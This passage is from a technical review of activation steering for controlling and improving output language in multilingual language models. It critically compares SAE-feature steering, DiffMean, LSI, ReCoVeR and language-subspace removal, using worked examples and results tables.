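A researcher can find a Spanish feature by applying DiffMean to the feature activations and taking the feature with the largest difference. To amplify it, they add a multiple of $d_j$ to $h$ instead of passing on $\hat h$, which would lose whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. To remove it, they usually subtract the component of $h$ along $d_j$, which is called directional ablation.

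Suppose $h = (2, 1)$ and the Spanish direction is $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. The part of $h$ along $d$ has size $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$. Ablation subtracts this part, giving $(2, 1) - 2d = (0.8, -0.6)$. Amplifying the feature by adding $5d$ gives $(2, 1) + 5d = (5, 5)$. Ablation can remove more than the Spanish feature, since other features may partly point in the same direction.

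### Steering with one feature or a few

In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to change Gemma-2-9B's output language with a single feature. At each layer, they used 1,000 translated sentence pairs per language to find the three features whose activations differed most between that language and English. They then raised one feature at a time by its average difference while the model continued 500 English prompts, such as "Artificial intelligence is important because".

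| Measure | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right language, one feature (%) | 97.8 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 85.2 |
| Right language, instruction (%) | 35.6 | 59.8 | 78.6 | 62.6 |
| Similarity to prompt, one feature | 0.509 | 0.435 | 0.458 | 0.395 |
| Similarity to prompt, instruction | 0.277 | 0.444 | 0.595 | 0.477 |

The abstract gives a more cautious "up to 90%". Early layers had little effect, and for Spanish and French the best results came from layers 29 to 36 of 42. It is impressive that a single direction out of 16,384 can do this, but the comparison with an instruction is weak because the instruction was given to a different, instruction-tuned version of the model, and the steering results are for whichever of three features did best on the test prompts themselves. The paper does not compare this method with DiffMean.

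The similarity scores also count every output in the wrong language as zero. Dividing them by the share of outputs in the right language gives the average similarity for those outputs alone, which is roughly 0.46 to 0.52 for steering and 0.74 to 0.78 for the instruction. Outputs in the right language therefore stayed much closer to the prompt with the instruction than with steering, though this may be partly because the instructed model simply translated the prompt.

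Deng and colleagues (2025) chose features by a score they call monolinguality, which measures how strongly a feature is tied to one language. According to *LangFIR*, they found that ablating such features harmed the model's performance in that language but not in others. They also used the features to control DiffMean, adding its vector only while features of the source language were active.

Both approaches need text in several languages, whereas *LangFIR* needs only text in the target language and random tokens. It takes 100 sentences and keeps the features that are active in a minimum share of them, set between 80 and 100%. Most of these features respond to elements such as punctuation and spaces, and are also active in random token sequences. The method therefore discards every feature that is equally frequent in the random sequences. On Llama 3.1 8B, this typically leaves fewer than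 five features per language. The steering vector is the sum of their directions, weighted by average activation.

Without the filter, the share of outputs in the right language fell about 18-fold. By contrast, ten sentences worked about as well as 100, and one feature worked nearly as well as several.

### Why the comparisons with DiffMean disagree

In *CLaS-Bench*, SAE steering scored half as much as DiffMean on Llama, while *LangFIR* reports that its own SAE vectors do best among all steering methods. Part of the explanation is that "SAE steering" refers to different things. In *CLaS-Bench*, it means DiffMean on all the features. If $e = h - \hat h$ is the part of a hidden state that the SAE fails to reconstruct, then

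$$\bar h_T - \bar h_S = W_{\text{dec}}(\bar f_T - \bar f_S) + (\bar e_T - \bar e_S)$$

The left side is ordinary DiffMean, and the first term on the right is the SAE version. The two differ only by the average error, so passing DiffMean through a good SAE changes little, and passing it through a bad one can lose the language. Selecting a few features is a different matter because it deliberately discards most of the difference. The translation scores in *LangFIR* (share in the right language times BLEU) show both effects:

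| Model | DiffMean | DiffMean through the SAE | DiffMean with Deng's switch | LangFIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3 | 14.7 | 9.0 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.9 | 23.2 | 10.8 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2 | 4.7 | 22.6 | 23.4 |

On Llama, one set of SAEs, Llama Scope, gives both the worst and the best result in the row. It evidently contains usable language features, but the full difference between languages in its features is a poor steering vector. *CLaS-Bench* used different SAEs, for the instruction-tuned Llama, so its low score may or may not have the same cause.

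*Multilingual Steering by Design* attributes such failures partly to SAEs trained mainly on English. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, it compares two sets of newly trained SAEs that differ only in their training text, which was English Wikipedia for one and Wikipedia in 21 languages for the other. In the test, the model translated an English sentence after a prompt in one language while being steered towards another. At layer 15 of Llama, steering with Llama Scope destroyed the text, which scored 2.7 on COMET, a measure of translation quality. The English-only SAE scored 71.6 and the multilingual one 73.3. At layer 14 of Gemma, the public SAE scored 61.8, the English-only one 73.2 and the multilingual one 73.6.

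So most of the improvement over the public SAEs at these layers does not come from multilingual text. Different architectures, training data or activation scales could explain it, particularly since each model had one fixed steering strength for all its SAEs. On Llama, the English-only SAEs produced the right language slightly more often than the multilingual ones (60.9% against 57.0% at layer 15), contrary to the paper's conclusion. Multilingual training helped translation quality more at some other layers, such as layer 13 of Llama (66.3 against 60.4). The paper did not include an ordinary DiffMean baseline, so these results don't show that SAE steering is better than DiffMean.

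*LangFIR* therefore provides the only direct evidence here that SAE features can steer better than DiffMean, and its lead is small and uneven. On Llama, it beats DiffMean in nine of twelve languages but almost fails in Vietnamese (4.5 against 19.7) and Dutch (2.7 against 23.7). On the question-answering task, it averages 19.4 against DiffMean's 18.9, and DiffMean scores higher on Gemma 3 4B. All twelve languages have a fair amount of training text, whereas *CLaS-Bench* includes lower-resource languages such as Tibetan and Maltese. For an operator who already has translated sentences, DiffMean is simpler and less likely to fail completely in one language. The few-feature approach makes more sense if a good SAE exists for the model and only target-language text is available.

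### Choosing a layer before steering

*Multilingual Steering by Design* also proposes a way to choose the layer without trying them all. At each layer, it computes the correlation between the DiffMean vectors of each pair of languages. The paper defines multilinguality, $f$, as the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix divided by the sum of all eigenvalues, and separability as $1-f$. It recommends layers where both are about 0.5. The rule selects layers 13 to 15 in Llama, and layers 14 and 23 in Gemma.

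The name "multilinguality" is misleading. Because each vector is a language's mean minus the mean of the rest, the vectors, suitably weighted, add up to zero and can't all point the same way. A high $f$ must mean that the languages lie on opposite sides of one main axis, such as Latin script against other scripts. The measure can still be useful for prediction, but the test covered only five layers per model. Layer 15 had the highest COMET score on Llama, and layer 14 had the highest on Gemma. On Gemma, only 24% of outputs were in the right language at layer 23, compared with 54% at layer 14.

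### Damage to other languages

Whether small units cause less damage depends on how researchers measure the damage. When Tang and colleagues switched off one language's neurons, the model became much worse at predicting text in that language, with little effect on most others. They also had Llama 2 70B answer open questions, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. The unmodified model's ratings ranged from 2.86 in Japanese to 4.30 in Chinese, and the table gives the changes from these ratings.

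| Neurons switched off | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.55 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 |
| Japanese | −1.09 | −1.02 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 |
| French | −0.61 | −0.10 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −0.30 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −0.12 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 |
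| Indonesian | −0.63 | −0.06 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 |
| *Random* | −0.12 | +0.13 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 |

Switching off one language's neurons made every other language worse in every case, by 0.63 points on average, compared with 1.39 for the language itself. Switching off Spanish neurons hurt French more than Spanish, and switching off Japanese neurons hurt Chinese slightly more than Japanese. Some of the small drops are no larger than those from switching off random neurons, but the drops between related languages clearly are larger. Shared neurons probably explain much of that effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found that Swedish and Danish share 290 language neurons, roughly 70% of each language's total.

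SAE features look more selective so far. *LangFIR* ablated a language's top two features, one layer at a time, and found that prediction got worse only in that language. English was an exception, since removing its features had almost no effect on any language. But the test covered only English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese, and no two of these are as close as Spanish and Portuguese. It also measured prediction, and neurons had looked selective by that measure too. Nobody has yet shown that SAE features avoid the damage that appeared in Tang's open-ended answers.

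### Do language neurons improve performance?

Activating a language's neurons doesn't reliably make a model better at tasks in that language. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, Mondal and colleagues (2025) found in *Language-Specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* that replacing the neurons' activations and fine-tuning the neurons each brought only limited gains on question answering and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

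Gurgurov and colleagues got better results on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, with addition instead of replacement. Most scores stayed about the same or improved modestly, by up to 10 to 20%. Translation and question answering benefited more than reading comprehension and inference, where some results got worse. This pattern would make sense if the neurons mainly help the model write in the right language, which matters for translation but not for choosing from a list of answers. Results in Hindi and Urdu also improved with the neurons of nearly every other language, which is hard to explain if the gain comes from knowledge of Hindi or Urdu.

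## Correcting wrong-language answers without losing accuracy

Language confusion means answering in a language the user did not ask for, whether for the whole answer, a few lines or a single word. In the monolingual setting, someone asks a question in German, for example, and expects a German answer without saying so. In the cross-lingual setting, the prompt requests another language, as when an English prompt ends with "Reply in Turkish". *CLaS-Bench* tested steering vectors as a replacement for an instruction, but a vector can also reinforce an instruction that the model often fails to follow. The difficulty is correcting the language without making the answers worse.

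### The Language Confusion Benchmark

The standard test is the Language Confusion Benchmark (LCB), from *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024). It has 2,600 monolingual and 4,500 cross-lingual prompts across 15 languages, and the cross-lingual prompts are all in English. It uses three scores:

- **Line-level pass rate (LPR)** is the share of responses in which every line is in the expected language, according to fastText.
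- **Word-level pass rate (WPR)** covers only the responses that pass the line test, and gives the share of them without a wrong word. In languages with a non-Latin script, a wrong word is an English dictionary word. In Latin-script languages, it is a word with a character from another script.
- **Language confusion pass rate (LCPR)** is the harmonic mean of the two.

If 80 of 100 responses to Arabic prompts are in Arabic on every line, and 4 of those 80 contain a stray English word, then LPR is 80%, WPR is 76/80 = 95%, and LCPR is 87%. WPR alone can mislead. If a model answers 99 of the 100 prompts in English and one entirely in Arabic, its WPR is 100%, but its LPR is 1% and its LCPR is 2%.

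The benchmark stops each response after 100 tokens, so it misses any later switch to another language. Its word test also doesn't catch an English word in a Spanish answer. None of the scores measures whether the answer is correct.

| Model (2024 versions) | LPR, monolingual | LPR, cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 81.4 |
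| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 |
| Command R+ (August) | 99.3 | 95.4 |

Llama improved greatly on this benchmark between versions 3 and 3.1. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same improvement in the 8-billion-parameter versions and attributes it to better multilingual tuning. The benchmark's monolingual setting is therefore close to solved for good models, but they can still improve in the cross-lingual setting.

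These commercial models are now old, but newer open models still have the problem. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) introduces a filter that blocks tokens from unwanted language families, and tests it on Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes models such as Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B at the exact token where the wrong language begins. It scores English words in two ways, as errors and as neutral, because English is often the natural choice for technical terms and banning it could reduce accuracy. Its pass rates are also defined differently from LCB's, so the numbers are not interchangeable.

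### Cheap fixes to try first

Llama 3's poor scores are partly due to prompts that don't specify the output language. In *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026) asked Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarise news articles in eight languages. When the prompt was written in the target language but didn't name the language to use, 98.5% of the Hindi summaries and 99.6% of the Korean ones were in the wrong language. Naming the language in the prompt cut this to 0.4% for Hindi, but only to 27.3% for Korean.

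One remedy for such persistent cases is to add a fixed amount to the output score of every token written in the target script. Suppose an English token has a probability of 60% and two Korean tokens have 30% and 10%. Adding 2 to both Korean scores multiplies their weight by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and after rescaling the three probabilities are 17%, 62% and 21%. The Korean tokens keep their 3:1 ratio, so the boost doesn't change which of them is more likely. In the experiment, the share of Korean summaries written in the wrong language fell to 10.4%, and overlap with the reference summaries rose slightly. The method identifies languages by their script, so it can do little when the wrong language shares the target's script, as English does with French.

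### LSI and ReCoVeR

Language steering at inference (LSI), from *Mitigating Language Confusion through Inference-Time Intervention* (2025), changes only part of the hidden state. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* describes it as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to recognise the language from hidden states. For each language $l$, build a mask $M_l$ that keeps the dimensions the probe relies on and sets the others to zero.
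2. Run $K$ prompts in the target language, once with the instruction alone and once with a worked example in that language added. Such examples are known to reduce confusion.
3. Average the masked difference between the two hidden states, and add it during generation with strength $\gamma$.

$$r_l = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} M_l \odot \left(h_k^{\text{example}} - h_k^{\text{no example}}\right), \qquad \hat h = h + \gamma\, r_l$$

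The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The added example mainly counteracts drift into English, the dominant language. It targets the wrong error when someone asks in French for a German answer, because the model is then more likely to stay in French than to switch to English.

ReCoVeR uses the vector described earlier, $r_l = v_l - c$, which is the average hidden state for language $l$ minus the average over all languages. It computes one for each layer from FLORES-200, a set of sentences translated into 200 languages. For a monolingual prompt, it adds $r_l$, scaled to length $\alpha$. For a cross-lingual one, it moves towards the target $t$ and away from the prompt's language $s$:

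$$\hat h = h + \alpha\,\frac{r_t - r_s}{\lVert r_t - r_s\rVert}$$

The shared average $c$ cancels here, because $(v_t - c) - (v_s - c) = v_t - v_s$. Cross-lingual ReCoVeR is therefore DiffMean between the two languages, but applied at every layer and to every token except the first. An optional last step multiplies $\hat h$ by $\lVert h\rVert / \lVert \hat h\rVert$, which restores the original length of the hidden state.

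Suppose hidden states have two numbers and average $(5, 6)$ for German, $(2, 2)$ for French and $(2, 1)$ for English. Then $c = (3, 3)$, the German vector is $(2, 3)$, and the French vector is $(-1, -1)$. For a French prompt that requests German, the difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. At $\alpha = 5$, the hidden state $(4, 3)$ moves to $(7, 7)$, and its length grows from 5 to about 9.9. Scaling it back to length 5 gives about $(3.5, 3.5)$, so only its direction has changed.

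ReCoVeR's best steering strengths ranged from 0.05 to 2, much smaller than those in *CLaS-Bench*. This makes sense because ReCoVeR intervenes at every layer and the prompt already indicates the language. Without an instruction in the prompt, Qwen needed a strength of 2 and Gemma needed 4. On Llama and Gemma, steering alone worked better than an instruction alone.

Early layers matter more here than they did for most single-layer vectors. In the paper's Qwen experiments, leaving out one layer at a time caused the largest losses for layers 1 and 2, followed by some of the last layers.

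### Language and accuracy side by side

*ReCoVeR the Target Language* tested both methods on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. The evaluation covers 18 languages and three benchmarks: LCB, the question-answering set MultiQ and the summarisation set CrossSum. On MultiQ, GPT-4o judged the answers, and a correct answer in the wrong language counted as wrong. These are the monolingual results in percent, where "language" means LPR:

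| Model | Method | LCB, language | MultiQ, language | MultiQ, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 98.7 | 94.5 | 64.4 |
| | LSI | 99.0 | 95.7 | 52.8 |
| | ReCoVeR | 99.1 | 93.8 | 61.3 |
| Qwen | None | 98.3 | 90.7 | 61.8 |
| | LSI | 98.0 | 92.7 | 51.0 |
| | ReCoVeR | 97.7 | 92.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma | None | 88.4 | 91.8 | 38.5 |
| | LSI | 90.2 | 93.5 | 34.8 |
| | ReCoVeR | 87.8 | 91.6 | 38.3 |

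(The paper describes LPR as a share of lines, where LCB counts whole responses. But for languages with 100 prompts its monolingual scores are nearly all whole numbers, which suggests that it counted responses too.)

LSI puts one or two percent more of the MultiQ answers in the right language, but lowers accuracy by 11.6 points on Llama, 10.8 on Qwen and 3.7 on Gemma. The small gain doesn't justify the loss. ReCoVeR loses much less accuracy, but in this setting it also does very little to correct the language of the answers. Its language scores are within about 1.5 points of the unmodified models', and are lower in four of the six cases. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama's accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points in five languages, but the model only had to output the letter of an option, so the test can't detect damage to longer answers.

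ReCoVeR helps mainly on cross-lingual prompts. The last column shows ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Method | LCB, language | MultiQ, language | MultiQ, correct | CrossSum, language | CrossSum, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 91.0 | 33.1 | 16.6 | 49.8 | 0.18 |
| | LSI | 92.9 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 46.1 | 0.16 |
| | ReCoVeR | 97.9 | 93.7 | 25.4 | 96.0 | 0.20 |
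| Qwen | None | 92.3 | 58.0 | 27.8 | 73.7 | 0.19 |
| | LSI | 91.4 | 53.4 | 23.8 | 71.4 | 0.18 |
| | ReCoVeR | 95.2 | 88.1 | 32.1 | 98.1 | 0.21 |
| Gemma | None | 81.8 | 35.7 | 17.9 | 51.0 | 0.17 |
| | LSI | 80.0 | 41.0 | 14.3 | 50.6 | 0.15 |
| | ReCoVeR | 94.5 | 76.1 | 27.4 | 85.0 | 0.20 |

The unmodified Llama scores 91.0 on LCB but 33.1 on MultiQ, mainly because the MultiQ prompts are in languages such as French, Swahili and Chinese. Most of this problem does not show up on a benchmark with only English prompts. When asked to summarise Spanish articles in French, Llama wrote none of its summaries in French without ReCoVeR and all of them in French with it.

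It is less clear whether ReCoVeR works "without sacrificing task performance", as its title claims. MultiQ accuracy rises when correct answers move into the right language, even if no more answers are correct, so part of the accuracy gain just repeats the language gain. Dividing accuracy by the language score gives a rough estimate of how often right-language answers were correct. Compared with no steering, ReCoVeR lowers this estimate from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 48% to 36% for Qwen, and from 50% to 36% for Gemma.

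Some of that fall is probably a selection effect, because the questions the unmodified model answers in the right language may be easier than the ones steering adds. But selection can't explain why the total number of correct right-language answers sometimes falls. In Swahili, ReCoVeR raised Llama's language score from 38.6 to 72.4, while accuracy fell from 22.2% to 13.1%. In Farsi, Qwen's language score rose from 55.9 to 97.2, while accuracy fell from 19.4% to 14.7%. Steering must have damaged some answers that were correct and in the right language. The average gain is worth having for someone who can't read the wrong-language answers, but the claim "without sacrificing" does not hold for every language. It would help to know how many answers were correct in any language before and after steering, but the paper does not report this.

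### Why does LSI lose accuracy?

The paper's explanation is that LSI changes only a subset of dimensions, so the steered hidden states are more likely to fall outside the range that later layers normally receive. In the earlier example, suppose the two numbers in a hidden state normally differ by no more than 1. Adding the full difference $(3, 4)$ to $(4, 3)$ gives $(7, 7)$, which is within that limit. A mask that keeps only the second number of the difference gives $(4, 7)$, where the numbers differ by 3, even though the state has moved less.

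This is plausible, but the paper presents it as a belief and does not test it. A direct test would run LSI without its mask, or ReCoVeR with one, at the same strength. The two methods also differ in the texts they compare, how they scale the vector and whether they restore its length. LSI may instead have been too strong. On Gemma, the strengths from the original LSI work made the model collapse, so the paper lowered them to 0.01. The paper reports accuracy at only one LSI setting per model and task.

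*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) uses another method, overwriting only the few hundred dimensions in which a language differs most from English. Without parallel text, it instead selects the dimensions that differ most between the language's own middle and final layers. With 400 of 4,096 dimensions overwritten at a single layer, about 91% of Llama 2 7B's translations were in the requested language. Overwriting more dimensions raised the language score but lowered BLEU. If anything, this is evidence against the idea that partial changes are harmful because they are partial, since changing more dimensions should then have helped.

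The comparison is confounded, though, because overwriting a dimension erases whatever content it held, while LSI adds to it. BLEU also covered only outputs in the right language, so a higher success rate may have brought in harder sentences. Word-overlap scores for question answering on Llama 2 7B also fell under this method, from 51 without steering to about 20, but the unsteered model answered in English about an English passage, while the steered model had to answer in German, Spanish or Chinese.

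The length of the hidden state does not clearly explain LSI's loss of accuracy either. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which steers models away from toxicity and towards emotions, found a consistent benefit from a set of measures that includes restoring the length, limiting how far a state can move along the steering vector and penalising repetition. The benefit may therefore not come from restoring the length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that two methods behaved differently even though both preserve length. ReCoVeR did not restore the length for Gemma's cross-lingual prompts, and accuracy on them rose by 9.5 points. LSI's accuracy loss is well documented for the settings in this one comparison, but its cause is still unknown.

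### Training the steering function

The fixed version of ReCoVeR adds the same vector whatever the model is writing about. The trained version, ReCoVeR+, adds a correction that also depends on the current hidden state. With column vectors, it is

$$h_+ = \hat h + BA\begin{bmatrix} h \\ r_t \\ r_s \end{bmatrix}$$

The matrix $A$ compresses the hidden state and both language vectors into 32 numbers, and $B$ turns these into a correction. The product $BA$ has the same low-rank form as a LoRA update, but it acts on the hidden state instead of changing one of the model's matrices. Llama's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so $A$ and $B$ together have 524,288 entries. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the fixed version.

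The fixed part uses $r_t - 0.9\,r_s$ so that the same function works in both the monolingual and cross-lingual settings. In the monolingual setting, $r_t$ and $r_s$ are equal, so $r_t - r_s$ would be zero. Subtracting only $0.9\,r_s$ leaves $0.1\,r_t$, which normalises to the same monolingual vector as before.

The training data consisted of 4,400 prompts and responses, which GPT-4o translated into 18 languages. The prompts did not name the answer language, so the function had to rely on the vectors. Training helped Gemma most with monolingual prompts, where its LCB score rose from 87.8 to 98.1 and its MultiQ accuracy from 38.3% to 47.4%. With cross-lingual prompts, Llama's accuracy rose from 25.4% to 40.6%, although slightly fewer of its answers were in the right language. Qwen's and Gemma's accuracy on these prompts rose by only 0.2 and 2.0 percentage points.

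The table shows cross-lingual results for test languages that were absent from training. LPR is averaged over Italian, Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese on LCB, and the other columns show accuracy on MultiQ.

| Model | Method | LCB, language | Basque, correct | Swahili, correct | Turkish, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 93.5 | 16.2 | 22.2 | 17.1 |
| | Fixed | 98.9 | 13.7 | 13.1 | 21.3 |
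| | Trained | 97.6 | 23.9 | 25.8 | 35.6 |
| Qwen | None | 92.8 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| | Fixed | 96.3 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 28.7 |
| | Trained | 98.1 | 12.7 | 9.6 | 27.3 |
| Gemma | None | 80.0 | 4.6 | 13.6 | 19.9 |
| | Fixed | 96.9 | 15.2 | 18.7 | 35.6 |
| | Trained | 98.5 | 7.6 | 16.7 | 24.5 |

The trained function carries over to new languages, since it beats the unmodified model in every column, but it does not always beat the fixed version. On Llama, its language scores are slightly worse in all four unseen LCB languages, although the paper says that it "consistently matches or surpasses" the fixed version on this measure. Training improves Llama's accuracy in Basque, Swahili and Turkish but lowers Qwen's and Gemma's in all three. An operator who needs a language outside the training set should therefore also test the fixed version.

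It is also unclear how much of the trained version's success comes from steering. The 4,400 examples are ordinary instruction data, and training on them could improve answers in any language. A LoRA update trained on the same examples without the language vectors would have separated the two effects, but the paper did not include one.

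## Improving reasoning and accuracy in weaker languages

ReCoVeR is meant to correct the language of an answer without changing its accuracy. Other interventions aim to improve accuracy, because a model that solves a problem in English often fails on a translation of it. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *When Less Language is More* that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct solves 92% of a set of school maths problems in English and 17% of the same problems in Swahili. They tried to narrow such gaps by removing information about the language from the hidden states. Other researchers add such information instead, and both groups report higher accuracy.

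### Finding and removing the language-specific subspace

The removal method comes from LSAR, which Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, developed for matching sentences across languages. (The paper first appeared in 2022.) For $L$ languages and hidden states of $d$ numbers, it works as follows:

1. Average the hidden states of many texts in each language at one layer. Stack the averages as the columns of a $d \times L$ matrix $M$.
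2. Subtract the average column (the shared part) from every column, as ReCoVeR does.
3. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which orders the directions in the remaining matrix by how much of the difference each accounts for. Keep the first $r$ as the columns of a matrix $M_s$. There are at most $L-1$, since the centred columns add up to zero.
4. When the model runs, find the part of the hidden state that lies in these directions and subtract a share $\lambda$ of it:

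$$\hat h = h - \lambda\, M_s M_s^\top h$$

Zhao and colleagues print the product in the wrong order, as $M_s^\top M_s$. They define $M_s$ as a $d \times r$ matrix, so this product is $r \times r$ and can't multiply a hidden state of $d$ numbers. Xie and colleagues have the correct order. Both papers also print $1/d$ instead of $1/L$ for the average in step 2. With $d$ in the thousands, using the printed formula would subtract almost nothing and leave the shared part among the directions to remove.

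Here is an example with three languages and hidden states of three numbers:

| Language | Mean | Minus the average (8, 9, 4) | Along (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Along (0.8, −0.6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (9, 2, 4) | (1, −7, 0) | −5 | 5 |
| Spanish | (1, 8, 4) | (−7, −1, 0) | −5 | −5 |
| Hindi | (14, 17, 4) | (6, 8, 0) | 10 | 0 |

SVD returns the two directions shown at the top of the last two columns. The first separates Hindi from English and Spanish, and the second separates English from Spanish. The squares in the fourth column add up to 150 and those in the fifth to 50, so the first direction accounts for 75% of the difference.

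If a Hindi sentence has the hidden state $(19, 17, 7)$, its component along the first direction is $0.6 \times 19 + 0.8 \times 17 = 25$. Removing all of this component gives $(19, 17, 7) - 25\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4, -3, 7)$, and removing a fifth of it ($\lambda = 0.2$) gives $(16, 13, 7)$. Removing both directions completely leaves $(0, 0, 7)$.

The Hindi average has a component of 22 in the first direction, so 3 of the 25 are specific to this sentence. Projection removes all 25, while DiffMean would subtract the same amount from every Hindi sentence and keep the 3. Projection can therefore damage a problem's content if some of it lies along a language direction.

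(LSAR has a further step that makes the shared part perpendicular to the language directions. In the example it changes the shared part from $(8, 9, 4)$ to $(0, 0, 4)$, but the directions to remove stay the same.)

Xie and colleagues tested this on sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into one vector for comparison. In matching sentences with their translations in 36 languages, removal raised the accuracy of mBERT from 37.5% to 44.6% and of XLM-R from 57.7% to 65.1%. It didn't help LaBSE, which had already learned from translated pairs. In a harder search task, where the candidate answers are in 11 languages at once, mBERT's score rose from 23.4 to 45.9, but subtracting each language's mean alone gave 44.7. Encoders also don't generate text, so there was no output language for LSAR to disrupt.

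### Removal in models that generate text

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to ten open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the language means from 7,500 machine-translated maths problems and changed only the hidden states of the prompt. In the middle layers, they removed up to 40% of the language component. In the higher layers, they used a negative $\lambda$, which amplified the component by up to 40%, so that the model would still answer in the right language.

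The main test was MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in 11 languages. These are the average scores in percent for five of the models, where fidelity is the share of answers in the language of the question:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fidelity before | Fidelity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 69.82 | 70.76 | 79.8 | 84.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.69 | 48.19 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
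| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 65.24 | 67.24 | 93.9 | 95.2 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84.15 | 85.42 | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.31 | 84.62 | 56.4 | 60.5 |

Average scores rose for all ten models, by 0.5 to 3.5 points. The gains were somewhat larger on XWinograd, which tests commonsense reasoning, and on a translated version of MMLU, at about 3 points each. Scores in individual languages can still fall. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Bengali dropped from 67.6% to 64.4%, although the paper's table bolds the lower number as the better one.

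Zhao and colleagues highlight Swahili, where they report gains "exceeding 10%" and scores that more than double. These are relative gains on low scores. The largest gain on MGSM is for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose accuracy doubles from 3.2% to 6.4%, or from 8 problems solved to 16.

Tuning may also explain part of the gains. The paper describes a grid search over $\lambda$ "to find the best results" and doesn't mention a separate set of questions for tuning. The search range includes zero, which means no change, so the best setting can hardly score below the baseline. The main experiments also lack a control that removes the same number of random directions.

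Removing language-specific information also improved results in English, which is a problem for the paper's explanation. The explanation is that this information interferes with reasoning, and that removing it helps other languages benefit from what the model learned in English. In the paper's plots, removal moves other languages towards English and barely moves English itself. Yet on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, English gained 5.6 points on MGSM, compared with an average of 3.3 for the other ten languages. On XWinograd, English improved in nine of the ten models, with an average gain of 2.3 points across all ten. Either small changes to English states have a large effect, or part of the gain has nothing to do with weaker languages.

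### What changes with strength and layer

On the three models in this test, accuracy rose as Zhao and colleagues removed more of the language component and fell when they amplified it, most steeply on QwQ-32B. This is the best evidence that the directions matter, because a random effect wouldn't produce such a consistent pattern.

But stronger removal also makes the models answer in English. For Thai questions on QwQ-32B, accuracy rose by more than 10 points while the share of answers in Thai fell from about 90% to below 40%. The share of answers in the question's language fell just as steeply for Bengali and Swahili, but far less for English and Chinese. The model may therefore have improved simply because it switched to the language in which it reasons best. Tamo and colleagues also saw higher accuracy and fewer answers in the question's language when they only changed the instructions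 to English. Determining whether removal itself improves reasoning would require the accuracy of the answers that stayed in Thai.

The layer study is consistent with the account at the start of the report. Removing the language component in the lower and middle layers raised accuracy and left the output language stable, but removing it in the upper layers sharply reduced the share of both reasoning and answers in the right language. The main experiments therefore amplify the component in the upper layers.

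### Moving a question towards English with a vector

Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, aim for English openly. They learn a vector $v$ that, when added at one layer, makes the hidden state of a question resemble that of its English translation. They learn it in two ways. One minimises the squared distance between the two states:

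$$\min_v \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert h_i^{\text{other}} + v - h_i^{\text{English}} \right\rVert^2$$

This objective has an exact solution, DiffMean, which is the average of $h_i^{\text{English}} - h_i^{\text{other}}$. Gradient descent takes longer to find it. The other method, BiPO, trains the vector $v$ on the model's outputs. Adding $v$ should make an English response more likely than one in the other language, and subtracting it should do the reverse.

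The table shows average accuracy in percent. Google Translate means translating each question into English first.

| Model | Method | MGSM | XCOPA | XNLI | M3Exam | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya23-8B | None | 32.6 | 81.6 | 49.9 | 46.9 | 45.3 |
| | Google Translate | 37.6 | 83.9 | 52.4 | 49.4 | 50.7 |
| | Distance | 35.7 | 81.6 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 47.6 |
| | BiPO | 38.6 | 86.1 | 58.5 | 52.7 | 49.0 |
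| Llama2-7B | None | 19.6 | 47.6 | 46.9 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| | Google Translate | 25.0 | 51.8 | 50.9 | 42.8 | 41.5 |
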